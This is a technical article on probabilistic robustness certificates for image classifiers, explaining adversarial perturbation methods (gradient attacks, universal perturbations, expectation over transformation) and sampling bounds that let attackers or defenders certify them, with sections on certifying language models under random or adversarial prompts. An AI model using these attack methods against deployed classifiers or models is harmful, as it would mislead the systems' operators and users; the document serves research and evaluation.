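# Probabilistic robustness certificates and their use in generating adversarial attacks

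## Adversarial perturbations, random transformations and what a certificate asserts

A probabilistic robustness certificate is a bound, computed from random samples, on how often a classifier's output stays the same under random changes to its input. In most published work, the classifier is a neural network that sorts images into categories. To check whether tilting the camera changes the label such a network assigns, an engineer can draw several hundred random tilts, count how many change the label, and use a standard statistical theorem to turn the count into a bound on the true rate. The bound has a stated chance of being wrong, because another set of tilts could give a different count.

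Defenders use certificates of this kind to show that a correct label is stable. Researchers who study attacks have found that the same calculation can also show that a wrong label produced by an attack is stable.

### Small changes that alter a label

A classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and computes a score for every category. The label it assigns, f(x), is the category with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change v, added to the image pixel by pixel, that makes f(x + v) wrong although a person sees the same picture.

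In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by adding a faint pattern to it. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the picture with its labels, which were "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

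That figure of 0.007 is a limit on the perturbation's norm, a measure of its size, and is usually written ε. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

To find the pattern, Goodfellow and his co-authors computed the gradient of the network's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel value would raise it. They then moved every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They explained that such tiny steps suffice because their effects add up. If a score is a weighted total of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then steps that all agree in sign with the weights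 shift the score by ε × m × n. With about 150,000 pixel values and ε = 0.007, the shift is roughly 1,050 times the average weight size.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each round computes

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

where L is the loss, y the true label, α a small step size, and Π a projection that returns the result to the allowed region around the original image. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. It is evidence about searches, though, and they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

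PGD builds a new perturbation for every image. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed pattern that causes errors on most images it is added to, so the attacker need not see the image in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built such patterns in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) by going through 10,000 images. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they added the smallest change that would push that image over the boundary to another label, then shrank the total back to the norm limit. With a limit of 10 on a pixel scale that runs to 255, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 images not used in the construction, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Those networks are now old, but researchers still use universal perturbations. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), a study of attacks on the image-and-text model CLIP,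 comes with a benchmark collection of them.

### Why an exact perturbation is fragile

In each of these methods, the attacker knows exactly how the perturbation will reach the network. In the weighted sum above, the panda's pattern had a plus wherever the weight was positive and a minus wherever it was negative. If the pattern turns by a few degrees before reaching the network, many of the signs land on the wrong pixels. If the rotation removes this agreement completely, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical shift falls from ε × m × n to about ε × m × √n. In the example, it falls from 1,050 times the typical weight to less than three times. Real networks are not weighted sums, so this is only a sketch of the mechanism.

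Changing the contrast disrupts the perturbation less, because it multiplies every entry by the same factor and keeps their signs. It undoes the attack only when the perturbation barely moved the image across the decision boundary, so that a slightly weaker perturbation would not cross it.

Experiments confirm the difference. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that are classified correctly after a transformation. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the images made by their one-step method and by its basic repeated version, and fewer than 20% of those made by a repeated method that aimed at the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the images made by the repeated methods. Kurakin and colleagues also photographed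 prints of the images. Among images that had fooled the network confidently in digital form, photographing undid 5.1% of the one-step attacks and 60% of the basic repeated ones at the same norm limit. They attributed the greater fragility of the attack from the stronger optimiser to subtle adjustments between exact pixel values. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) concluded more broadly, from tests at different distances, that moving the camera severely disrupted most attacks.

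Random transformations can weaken universal perturbations even more. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2022) considered a pattern that is separate from the image, such as a sticker on a camera lens, and so can shift or rotate independently of it. A standard universal perturbation changed 95.5% of labels on a set of ImageNet photographs when they added it exactly as computed. It changed an average of 52.6% when they randomly shifted it by up to two pixels in each direction, and 16.3% when they randomly rotated it by up to 20 degrees.

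What the transformation acts on matters a good deal. When a mixture of small rotations, shifts, shears, rescalings and contrast changes was applied to the pattern alone, the average was 13.6%. In the conference version of the paper, Xu and Singh (2024) applied the same mixture to the whole perturbed image, and the standard perturbation still changed 75.6% of labels. The transformations themselves may have caused some of those changes, since they can alter a label without an attack.

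### Optimising for the average

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered the fragility problem by putting the transformations inside the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), searches for an altered image x′ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

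Here t is a random transformation, E is the average over transformations that might occur, d measures the visible difference from the original image x, and λ sets the weight of that difference. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so at each gradient step the method samples new transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves in the average direction. This procedure does little to favor a pattern that works at only one angle.

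In their main 2017 experiment, Athalye and colleagues chose a random target label for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested every finished attack on 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label for 96.4% of the transformations. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, a turtle in 2, and something else in 16. An attack that must work across a wider range of transformations generally needs a larger, more visible perturbation.

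An average success rate can hide weak cases. For 200 simulated 3D objects, the mean success rate was 83.4%, but the standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points, and some objects had success rates far below the mean. To know how often a perturbation works well enough, an attacker or auditor needs a measure other than the average.

### The transformation set and two success rates

That measurement begins with a transformation set T, which consists of the changes that may occur and a rule for drawing one at random. For example, T could be rotations within 10 degrees, with every angle equally likely. The rule is part of the definition because the same rotations would give different probabilities if small angles were more likely. Here τ denotes one transformation drawn from T, and τ(u) denotes the perturbation u after that transformation.

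The universal success rate of u is the share of images whose label changes when u is added:

U(u) = Pr over images x of [ f(x + u) ≠ f(x) ]

The robust success rate is the probability that the perturbation, after a random transformation, still has a universal success rate above a chosen threshold γ:

R(u) = Pr over transformations τ of [ U(τ(u)) > γ ]

Both definitions follow Xu and Singh, who also require the transformed perturbation to stay within the norm limit. The definition of U counts any change of label as a success, even when the classifier's original label was wrong and the new one is correct.

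An invented example shows how the two rates are related. It has ten images, a threshold of 0.6, and two perturbations, A and B, each applied in one of five equally likely rotations.

| Rotation of the perturbation | Labels changed by A | Labels changed by B |
|---|---|---|
| −9° | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| −4° | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 1° | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5° | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 8° | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
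| **Average universal success rate** | **0.64** | **0.60** |
| **Robust success rate** | **0.6** | **0.8** |

For A, three of the five copies exceed the threshold. The copy at 8 degrees changes exactly six labels and fails, because the definition requires more than 0.6. For B, four of the five copies exceed the threshold, although its average is lower. A method would therefore select A if it maximised the average and B if it maximised the robust success rate.

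The two measures also differ on real data. Xu and Singh found that the standard perturbation had an average universal success rate of 52.6% under two-pixel shifts but a robust success rate of only 35.9% at the threshold of 0.6. Under 20-degree rotations, its robust success rate was 0.0%. It still changed some labels, but no more than 60% of the total in any sampled rotation.

### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

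In the invented case, the five copies were the only ones possible, so the robust success rates are exact. Real rotations can take any angle, so five copies would be a random sample, and A's three passes out of five would estimate an unknown true rate. Sampling introduces a second probability, which readers easily confuse with the first.

The quantity of interest is the probability over transformations, which is a fixed property of the perturbation and the classifier. The error chance is how often the whole sampling procedure would produce a false bound if it were repeated from the start. Drawing more samples reduces the error chance or narrows the bound, but it does not make the perturbation more dependable.

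Xu and Singh built a perturbation designed to withstand random noise of up to 0.3 in each of its entries. They tested it on 738 random noise draws, a number given by a formula derived in the next section, and counted a draw as a success if the perturbation changed more than 80% of the labels. The estimated robust success rate was 96.1%. With an accuracy level of 0.05 and an error chance of 0.05, they concluded with 95% confidence that the true rate was above 91.1%. The 95% means that a procedure producing statements of this kind is wrong at most one time in twenty; it is not the attack's success rate. Up to 8.9% of noise draws may still leave the perturbation below the 80% threshold. The bound applies only to the finite set of images on which they counted the labels, and extending it to all photographs would need a further argument.

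### The same statement for defender and attacker

The calculation does not depend on whether the stable label is correct. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) defines probabilistic vulnerability as the probability that a classifier errs on a random perturbation of an image, and probabilistic robustness as one minus that probability. A proof that robustness is at least 0.97 is therefore also a proof that a random perturbation succeeds as an attack at most 3% of the time. Likewise, a lower bound on the attack's success rate gives an upper bound on the classifier's robustness.

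The attacker can also centre the calculation on the altered image. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines local robustness as the probability that a randomly perturbed copy of an input keeps the label the model gave the input. If 980 of 1,000 random rotations of the clean panda photograph keep the label "panda", the defender has good evidence that the correct label is stable. The same count for "gibbon" on the altered photograph gives the attacker equally good evidence, from the same formula and with the same chance of error, that the attack is dependable. Definitions based on the true label don't count a stable wrong label as robust. *PRBench*, a benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), counts the copies that receive the true label, so the altered panda would score close to zero. The two definitions agree on a correctly classified image.

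Zhao proposes using the attacker's version to train more robust networks. The method searches near each training image for the centre of the widest ball in which every input is adversarial, then trains the network on that centre. Zhao leaves finding an efficient way to do this search to future research.

The formula is the same for attacker and defender, but their circumstances often differ. An attacker's sticker may tilt on the lens by accident, and a random draw models such accidents fairly well. A defender may face an opponent who searches for the one rotation in a thousand that changes the prediction, and a high probability of stability is weak protection against that opponent. Zhao therefore recommends the probabilistic measure for benign settings and the worst-case measure for security. Across the 229 trained models in *PRBench*, training against worst-case attacks usually improved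 both kinds of robustness, whereas methods aimed at probabilistic robustness produced lower worst-case robustness but better accuracy on unaltered images.

A deterministic certificate proves that a property holds at every point of a region, for example that the label stays "panda" at every angle between −10 and 10 degrees. It involves no random draws and has no chance of error. It is usually based on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs for the whole region at once.

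## Estimating a success probability from random draws

Certifying a perturbation by sampling only requires running the classifier and counting the results. To estimate the robust success rate p of a finished perturbation u, an attacker draws n transformations of u and adds each transformed copy to every test image. A draw counts as a success if the share of changed labels exceeds the threshold γ. The estimate p̂ is the proportion of successes. With 709 successes in 738 draws, p̂ is 96.1%.

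The attacker must finish the perturbation u before drawing the samples used to estimate its success probability. If the attacker adjusts u until it does well on particular draws, those draws are no longer a fair sample.

Running the network accounts for most of the computation. With 738 transformations and 1,000 test images, one estimate takes 738,000 classifications. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, Xu and Singh's estimates took an average of 19 minutes for their full ImageNet test set and 36 seconds for a batch of 32 images.

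### Deriving the number of draws

The estimate will rarely equal p exactly. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how often the two differ by ψ or more:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ψ ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nψ²)

The proof is short, and it shows where each assumption enters. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the results of the draws, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let s be any positive number. The estimate is too high by at least ψ exactly when exp(s · Σ(Xᵢ − p)) is at least exp(snψ). A quantity that is never negative and has average A can reach a level B with probability at most A/B. Therefore

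P( p̂ − p ≥ ψ ) ≤ E[ exp(s · Σ(Xᵢ − p)) ] / exp(snψ)

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and because the draws are independent, the average of that product equals the product of the n separate averages. Hoeffding showed that each average is at most exp(s²/8) for any p. The right-hand side is then at most exp(ns²/8 − nsψ), which is smallest at s = 4ψ, where it equals exp(−2nψ²). The same argument bounds the chance that the estimate is too low by ψ, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2. Bounds derived this way from the average of an exponential are called Chernoff-type bounds.

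If the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality is to be no larger than the error chance φ, taking logarithms gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

For ψ = φ = 0.05, the attacker needs 738 draws, since ln(40) is about 3.689 and dividing it by 0.005 gives 737.8. Other values of ψ and φ require the following numbers of draws.

| Accuracy level ψ | Error chance φ | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
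| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,952 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,060 |
| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 2,902 |

Halving the margin ψ quadruples the number of draws, because the formula divides by the square of ψ. Reducing the error chance adds comparatively few draws, because the number grows only with the logarithm of its inverse. With roughly four times as many draws, an attacker can either halve the margin or cut the error chance from one in twenty to one in a million.

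### Why the size of the image does not matter

The formula does not depend on the number of pixels or the number of ways a transformation can vary. Each draw may change 150,000 pixel values in a complicated way, but the attacker records only whether it succeeded. The distribution of the number of successes in n independent draws therefore depends only on n and p, as it does for tosses of a biased coin.

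A grid search needs far more evaluations as parameters are added. The hardest mixture that Xu and Singh tested has seven parameters: an angle, two shifts, a shear, a scale, a contrast and a brightness. Ten values of each would make ten million combinations, while 738 random draws estimate the success rate as accurately for seven parameters as for one. Each draw does take longer to evaluate with a larger image or network.

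738 draws are enough because the procedure estimates a proportion and does not guarantee success on any particular transformation. If the perturbation fails on a region of transformations with probability 0.001, all 738 draws will miss that region about 48% of the time.

### When only the lower limit matters

An attacker who wants to show that a perturbation is dependable has no use for an upper limit on its success rate, and neither has a defender who wants to show that a label is stable. Both can drop the factor of 2, which came from adding the two directions of error. The rule becomes

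n ≥ ln(1/φ) / (2ψ²)

With ψ = φ = 0.05, it gives 600 draws instead of 738. Alternatively, the attacker can keep all 738 draws and narrow the margin from 5 percentage points to 4.5, which raises the lower limit for 709 successes from 91.1% to 91.6%.

An analyst has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided confidence interval before seeing the results. Reporting whichever limit is more impressive after seeing the count gives two chances of error, because either the lower or the upper limit could be wrong.

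### The exact interval

Hoeffding's inequality usually gives a wider margin than necessary, because the factor exp(s²/8) has to be large enough for every possible value of p. The estimate varies most when p = 50%. With 738 draws, its standard deviation is 1.8 percentage points at p = 50% and 0.7 points at p = 96%, but Hoeffding's margin is the same in both cases.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, uses the distribution of the count itself. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out the two equations that define it. Let k be the number of successes and α the error chance, which plays the same part as φ above. The lower limit is the value p_low for which

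P( k or more successes in n draws, if the true rate is p_low ) = α/2

The upper limit is the value p_high for which

P( k or fewer successes in n draws, if the true rate is p_high ) = α/2

If the true rate were below p_low, a count as high as k would occur less than α/2 of the time. The interval excludes such rates, and likewise those above p_high, where a count as low as k would be that rare. For a one-sided limit, the attacker solves only one equation, with α in place of α/2. Statisticians call the interval exact because it does not approximate the binomial distribution. Its actual error probability is usually somewhat below α because counts are whole numbers.

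For k greater than zero, software computes the one-sided lower limit as the α-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which is defined on the range from 0 to 1. *RubricWorld* (2026) notes that the quantile is only a way of computing the bound, so using it does not assume a Bayesian prior on p.

The two methods compare as follows for 738 draws and an error chance of 0.05.

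| Successes | Hoeffding interval | Exact interval | Hoeffding, lower limit only | Exact, lower limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 369 (50.0%) | 45.0–55.0% | 46.3–53.7% | 45.5% | 46.9% |
| 709 (96.1%) | 91.1–100% | 94.4–97.4% | 91.6% | 94.7% |
| 738 (100%) | 95.0–100% | 99.5–100% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

The exact interval is only modestly narrower than Hoeffding's when the success rate is near 50%. At 709 successes, however, it is about a third as wide, and an attacker who reports 91.1% could use the same draws to support a figure more than three percentage points higher.

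If every draw succeeds, as in the last row, the equation for the one-sided lower limit reduces to pⁿ = α, so the limit is α^(1/n). For α = 0.05 this is close to 1 − 3/n. The lower limit of the two-sided interval is (α/2)^(1/n). With the one-sided limit, 59 successes in a row are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least 95%, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 600. For a rate of at least 99%, the numbers are 299 and 14,979.

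The count of 709 is reconstructed from the 96.1% that Xu and Singh published, and their figures do not quite fit the 738 draws they describe. The same table reports a result of 99.0%, which is impossible with 738 draws because 730 successes round to 98.9% and 731 to 99.1%. Every percentage in the table matches a count out of 103. If they used 103 draws, Hoeffding's two-sided margin would be 13.4 points, and the lower limit for the 96.1% result would fall to 82.7%. The exact one-sided limit for 99 successes in 103 draws is 91.3%, so their conclusion that the true rate exceeds 91.1% could still be true, but Hoeffding's inequality would not establish it.

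Hoeffding's inequality remains useful for planning because it gives a sample size before anyone knows p. It also applies to averages of any numbers between 0 and 1, whereas the exact interval applies only to counts of successes. An attacker can therefore use it to estimate the average universal success rate over 738 random transformations, again with a margin of 5 points. The attacker can also estimate that average with 738 classifications instead of 738,000 by drawing a new random image with each transformation and recording whether its label changes. This estimate applies to the whole population from which the images come, but the attacker cannot use this method to estimate how often a transformed perturbation passes the threshold γ.

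### What the draws must satisfy

Both methods require independent draws from one stated distribution. Independence is easy to lose when the transformations come from recordings. Suppose an engineer films a sticker on a shaking lens and uses 738 consecutive frames, but the sticker moves so slowly that the frames show only 82 distinct tilts, each repeated nine times. The engineer then has 82 draws, and the proper Hoeffding margin is 15 points instead of 5. The formula cannot reveal this error because it uses only the number of draws entered.

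The distribution the draws come from matters as much. A perturbation that works at every angle up to 9.5 degrees in either direction and fails beyond that has a 95% success rate if all angles within 10 degrees are equally likely. If the sticker has come loose and always hangs between 8 and 10 degrees from its proper position, with all angles in that range equally likely, the rate is 75%. More draws from the first distribution would estimate the 95% more precisely but would not reveal the lower rate.

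Xu and Singh also assume that the transformed perturbations have a well-defined probability density from which they can sample, although the derivation above doesn't use one. They claim a guarantee for uniform random noise but none for rotations and similar changes. The rotated copies of a fixed pattern form a thin curve in the space of all patterns, so they have no density there in the usual sense. The bound still holds if the attacker draws angles independently from a stated distribution, because every draw then has the same probability of success. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) accordingly give statistical guarantees for rotations, colour shifts and blurring in *PRoA*, a method for assessing classifiers.

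An engineer must also fix the number of draws in advance, because stopping when the estimate looks favourable will overstate the success rate. *PRoA* uses the results to decide when to stop, so it relies on a different inequality. Repeatedly checking an attack while still optimising it causes a related problem.

### What the bound can do without

The derivation uses no gradients and assumes nothing about the network's layers. It also does not require that small changes in the input produce small changes in the output. Even if a classifier's label changed unpredictably from one angle to the next, the attack would still succeed at a definite proportion of angles, and the count would estimate that proportion. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend can therefore treat the classifier as a black box and observe only its outputs. In *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, Hong,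 Zhang and colleagues (2023) compute a lower limit on an attack's success in the same way. They add random noise to an altered image and count how many of the noisy copies the classifier gets wrong, using only the labels it returns.

Other methods look inside the network instead of counting outcomes. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how far a language model's internal values drift when a prompt undergoes random changes of format or spelling. One version of the limit uses a Lipschitz constant, which is a ceiling on how fast an output can change with its input. This limit grows with the square root of the number of input values, whereas an estimate from counting does not depend on that number. Another version replaces the Lipschitz constant with a variance.

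So far, the guarantees from these formulas are weak. Zhou and colleagues tested three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, separately for changes of format and of text. With a Hoeffding-type bound, they could certify on average 0% to 12.4% of the examples, depending on the model and the kind of change. After they corrected the models for the average drift, the range was 1.6% to 31.0%. They describe the inequalities behind the certificates as conservative.

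### Language models under random prompts

The exact interval needs only a model's answers, so it also works for language models whose internals are secret. An evaluator specifies a distribution of prompts, draws prompts from it independently, and has a person, a simple rule or another model judge whether each answer is acceptable. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2024) applies the method to prompts with random prefixes and bounds the probability of an unbiased answer. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) bounds the probability of a correct answer in general knowledge and precision medicine, and reports weaknesses exposed by ordinary noise in the prompts.

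In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed the most general version, a programming language for such tests in which every program draws its prompts independently from the same distribution. They certified that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave unsafe or incorrect answers with a probability of at least 90% on driving scenes with a right turn in rainy weather. They also found with 95% confidence that the small model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

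The statistics in this work are sound, but they account only for sampling error. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in twenty, the interval will be correct for the probability that an answer is flagged, but not for the probability that it is unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the judge's accuracy and leave developing better judges to other research.

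When there are many certificates, 99% confidence in each one does not give 99% confidence that all of them are correct. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one million random samples for each of 50 harmful prompts to compute a 99% lower confidence bound on how often a detector recognises the prompt as harmful. The full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 processors. The paper makes clear that the 99% applies to each prompt separately. If each bound had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the 50 was wrong would be 39.5%. Reducing the error probability to 0.0002 per prompt would give 99% joint confidence. Under Hoeffding's one-sided inequality, this would take less than twice as many samples for the same accuracy.

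Rare events are harder to estimate from random draws. If one answer in a million is harmful, 10,000 samples will contain no harmful answer 99% of the time. Nazeri and colleagues sampled a model's answers to a fixed prompt and found no harmful ones when the model's randomness was set low. The exact interval then has a lower limit of zero, which is uninformative because it holds for any model. They instead search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to those they find. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a lower bound with no sampling error. Computing it requires access to the model's internal activations and the probability of each word it might produce.

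## Tighter bounds and rare failures under image transformations

Estimating a failure rate by counting takes few draws when an attack works 96% of the time, but far more when failures are rare. If one random transformation in a million changes an image's label, an engineer needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing even one change. Measuring the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its size takes about 100 million draws. Using Hoeffding's inequality to get a one-sided margin of one in a million takes 1.5 trillion.

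The label stays the same in almost all of these draws. Counting records only whether the label changed, but the classifier also computes a score for every category, and those scores show whether the label came close to changing. Researchers have used the scores, or the network's weights, to reduce the number of draws substantially. These methods usually rely on an assumption that counting does not need.

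### Measuring how far the scores move

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) gives an upper bound on the probability that a random transformation of an image changes the label a classifier assigns to it. The bound is based on how much the classifier's scores change. The method needs the image, a rule for drawing transformations, and a classifier whose scores are probabilities that add up to one.

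For each draw, the method computes Z, the largest change in any category's score. It compares Z with d, which is half the gap between the two highest scores on the original image. If the scores are 0.80 for "panda" and 0.10 for "gibbon", d is 0.35. As long as no score moves by as much as 0.35, "panda" stays above 0.45 and every other category stays below it. The label can therefore change only if Z is at least d. For any positive number s,

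P( Z ≥ d ) ≤ E[ exp(sZ) ] / exp(sd)

This is the Chernoff-Cramér bound, which follows from the same argument as the first step in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. If the scores always moved by 0.05, setting s = 100 would give a limit of about one in ten trillion. The method tries 500 values of s and keeps the smallest limit. An attacker could also apply the bound to an adversarial image, with d equal to half the wrong label's lead.

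The true average of exp(sZ) is unknown, so the method uses the average over n draws. This estimate can be much too low because the exponential magnifies large movements so strongly that a few rare ones can make up most of the true average. Suppose the scores move by 0.05 in 999 of 1,000 transformations and by 0.45 in the remaining one. A sample of 200 draws has an 82% chance of missing the large movement. If it does, and s = 100, the method gives a limit of one in ten trillion on the probability that Z exceeds d, although the true probability is one in a thousand.

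As a safeguard, Pautov and colleagues repeat the calculation k times with new draws and keep the largest result. The final limit can be too low only if every run came out too low. They also divide the result by 0.9, to allow for an average that falls up to 10% short. With their settings of n = 200 and k = 30, the probability that a single run falls further short than that is at most

1 / (1 + 2/C²)

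where C is the coefficient of variation of exp(sZ), meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean. If C is 1, this is one in three for a single run, and about five in a quadrillion for all 30 runs together. Pautov and colleagues quote a more cautious figure of about one in a billion.

Their theorem assumes that C is close to 1, and the protection depends heavily on this. If C is 10, the formula gives an upper bound of 55% on the probability that all 30 runs fall short. In the invented example, C is about 32. An engineer cannot reliably check the assumption from the same draws, because a sample that misses the rare movements will also make C look small. Another gap in the proof is that it treats s as fixed in advance, while the method chooses s after seeing the draws.

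Pautov and colleagues tested 500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For an ordinarily trained network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, they certified 71.0% of the images at a failure probability below one in 10,000, and 64.6% at below one in ten billion. The network classified 73.4% correctly at every angle on a test grid, so the bound was fairly tight. It was looser for contrast changes, where they certified 69.6% of the images at the one-in-10,000 level, while 91.6% passed the grid test.

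Each certificate took 6,000 draws. Supporting a limit of one in ten billion by counting alone would take about 30 billion draws without a failure, so that limit depends almost entirely on the assumption about C. One result suggests that the assumption sometimes fails. For combined changes of scale and brightness, 10.4% of images were certified even at the strictest level, but only 10.2% passed the grid test. If both figures describe the same 500 images, at least one image with a certified failure rate below one in ten billion failed on a coarse grid. The failing region could be that small, but the limit was more likely too low.

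### Drawing until the answer is clear

An engineer often only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some tolerance, such as 5%. A few dozen draws are enough for an image whose label changes half the time, but an image whose failure rate is close to the tolerance may need many thousands. In *PRoA*, Zhang and colleagues therefore let the results determine the number of draws.

Ordinary confidence intervals hold only for a number of draws fixed in advance, so Zhang and colleagues use an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality. Its margin after n draws is

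√( [ 0.6 · ln(log₁.₁(n) + 1) + ln(24/φ)/1.8 ] / n )

This margin holds whenever the engineer stops, with an error chance of φ. The first term, which grows very slowly with n, accounts for the repeated checking. At 738 draws and φ = 0.05, the margin is 9.0 percentage points, compared with 5 for the ordinary inequality.

The method draws a batch of transformations and finds the proportion that move the scores by less than d, the same condition as in *CC-Cert*. If this proportion minus the margin is at least 95%, it certifies the image. If the proportion plus the margin is below 95%, it rejects the image. Otherwise it draws another batch, up to a maximum number. With φ = 0.05, flexible stopping saves draws on fragile images, since the method can reject an image after 28 draws if half of them fail. But an image that never fails needs about 2,430 draws, compared with 59 for the exact one-sided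 limit.

Unlike *CC-Cert*, this method assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores. However, it counts a transformation as a failure when the scores change a lot but the label stays the same, so it may certify too few images.

With a one-in-ten-billion chance of error, Zhang and colleagues certified 54% of ImageNet images for a ResNet-50 network under rotations of up to 30 degrees, using an average of 5,820 draws per image. Under blurring, they certified only 17%, using an average of 2,420 draws. The 5% tolerance makes a large difference to such figures. On CIFAR-10, they certified 67.1% of images under rescaling by up to 30%, with a one-in-10,000 chance of error, but only 45.4% were classified correctly at every point on a grid.

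Adaptive stopping does not reduce the number of draws needed to rule out rare failures. With a tolerance of one in a million and φ = 0.05, an image that never failed would need about seven trillion draws.

### Calculating the probability without draws

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) computes, without sampling, a lower bound on the probability that the original label still scores higher than a given rival label. The method needs the network's weights, an image, and a distribution of random pixel noise with a maximum size ε.

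Let g(x) be the original label's score minus the rival's. Bound propagation produces two linear functions that enclose g for every x within ε of the image:

A·x + a ≤ g(x) ≤ B·x + b

Whenever the lower function is positive, the original label beats the rival. With random noise, the lower function is a weighted sum of random pixel values, which is much easier to analyse than the network itself. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and symmetric around zero, Hoeffding's inequality for sums gives

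P( g > 0 ) ≥ 1 − exp( −μ² / (2ε²‖A‖²) )

Here μ is the lower function's value on the unaltered image, which must be positive, and ‖A‖ is the L2 norm of the function's weights. Weng and colleagues call the resulting 99.99% a confidence level, but it is a probability over the noise. The limit is calculated without sampling, so there is no chance that sampling error makes it wrong.

A deterministic certificate has to allow for every pixel moving in the worst direction, so μ must exceed ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a 99.99% guarantee, μ only has to reach about 4.3 × ε × ‖A‖. With 784 pixels and weights of equal size, the deterministic threshold is 6.5 times the probabilistic one. The probabilistic threshold is lower because random changes rarely all push the score in one direction. They partly cancel, which is also why rotating a perturbation weakens it.

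The measured gains were much smaller than 6.5 times. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the guaranteed noise size for a network with two layers of 20 neurons rose 78.9%, from 0.02746 to 0.04912. For a network with five layers of 2,048 neurons on CIFAR-10, it rose 1.6% with a simple way of fitting the linear functions and 15.8% with a better one. The gains were probably smaller because linear functions follow the network less closely as the region grows. Lowering the guarantee from 99.99% to 5% raised the small MNIST network's noise size only to 0.05307, so the loose fit seems to matter more than the noise.

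Weng and colleagues also give a formula for Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size. They limit its standard deviation to a third of ε, so that the noise in each pixel stays within ε 99.7% of the time. But if the noise is independent across pixels, all 784 pixels of a digit stay within ε in only about 12% of draws. The linear functions are valid only in those draws, so the Gaussian results are approximations. The method does not cover rotations, where a single angle determines how all the pixels change.

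### Reaching rare failures in stages

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates very small failure rates using multi-level splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones that are easy to estimate. For example, a probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The technique dates from the early 1950s, when Kahn and Harris used it to study how particles pass through a material.

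The method needs a distribution of inputs and a number that measures how close each input is to failure. For a classifier, this number is the highest score among the other labels minus the original label's score. It is negative while the classifier keeps the original label and reaches zero when the label is about to change.

The procedure starts with 10,000 random copies of the image. It finds the level that the top tenth of the copies exceed, discards the rest, and duplicates the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Many of these are identical, so it moves each one through a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the copy below the level. The moved copies are approximately a random sample of all inputs above the level. The procedure sets a new level that the top tenth of them exceed and repeats the process until the level reaches zero. Multiplying the proportions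 that survived each stage gives the estimated failure rate.

Webb and colleagues used 1,000 steps per copy, so each level took ten million runs of the network. For a failure rate of one in a million, splitting needs about 50 million runs in total, half as many as counting needs for a standard error of 10%. The savings grow as failures become rarer, and at a rate of one in a trillion, splitting needs roughly 110 million runs, compared with 100 trillion for counting.

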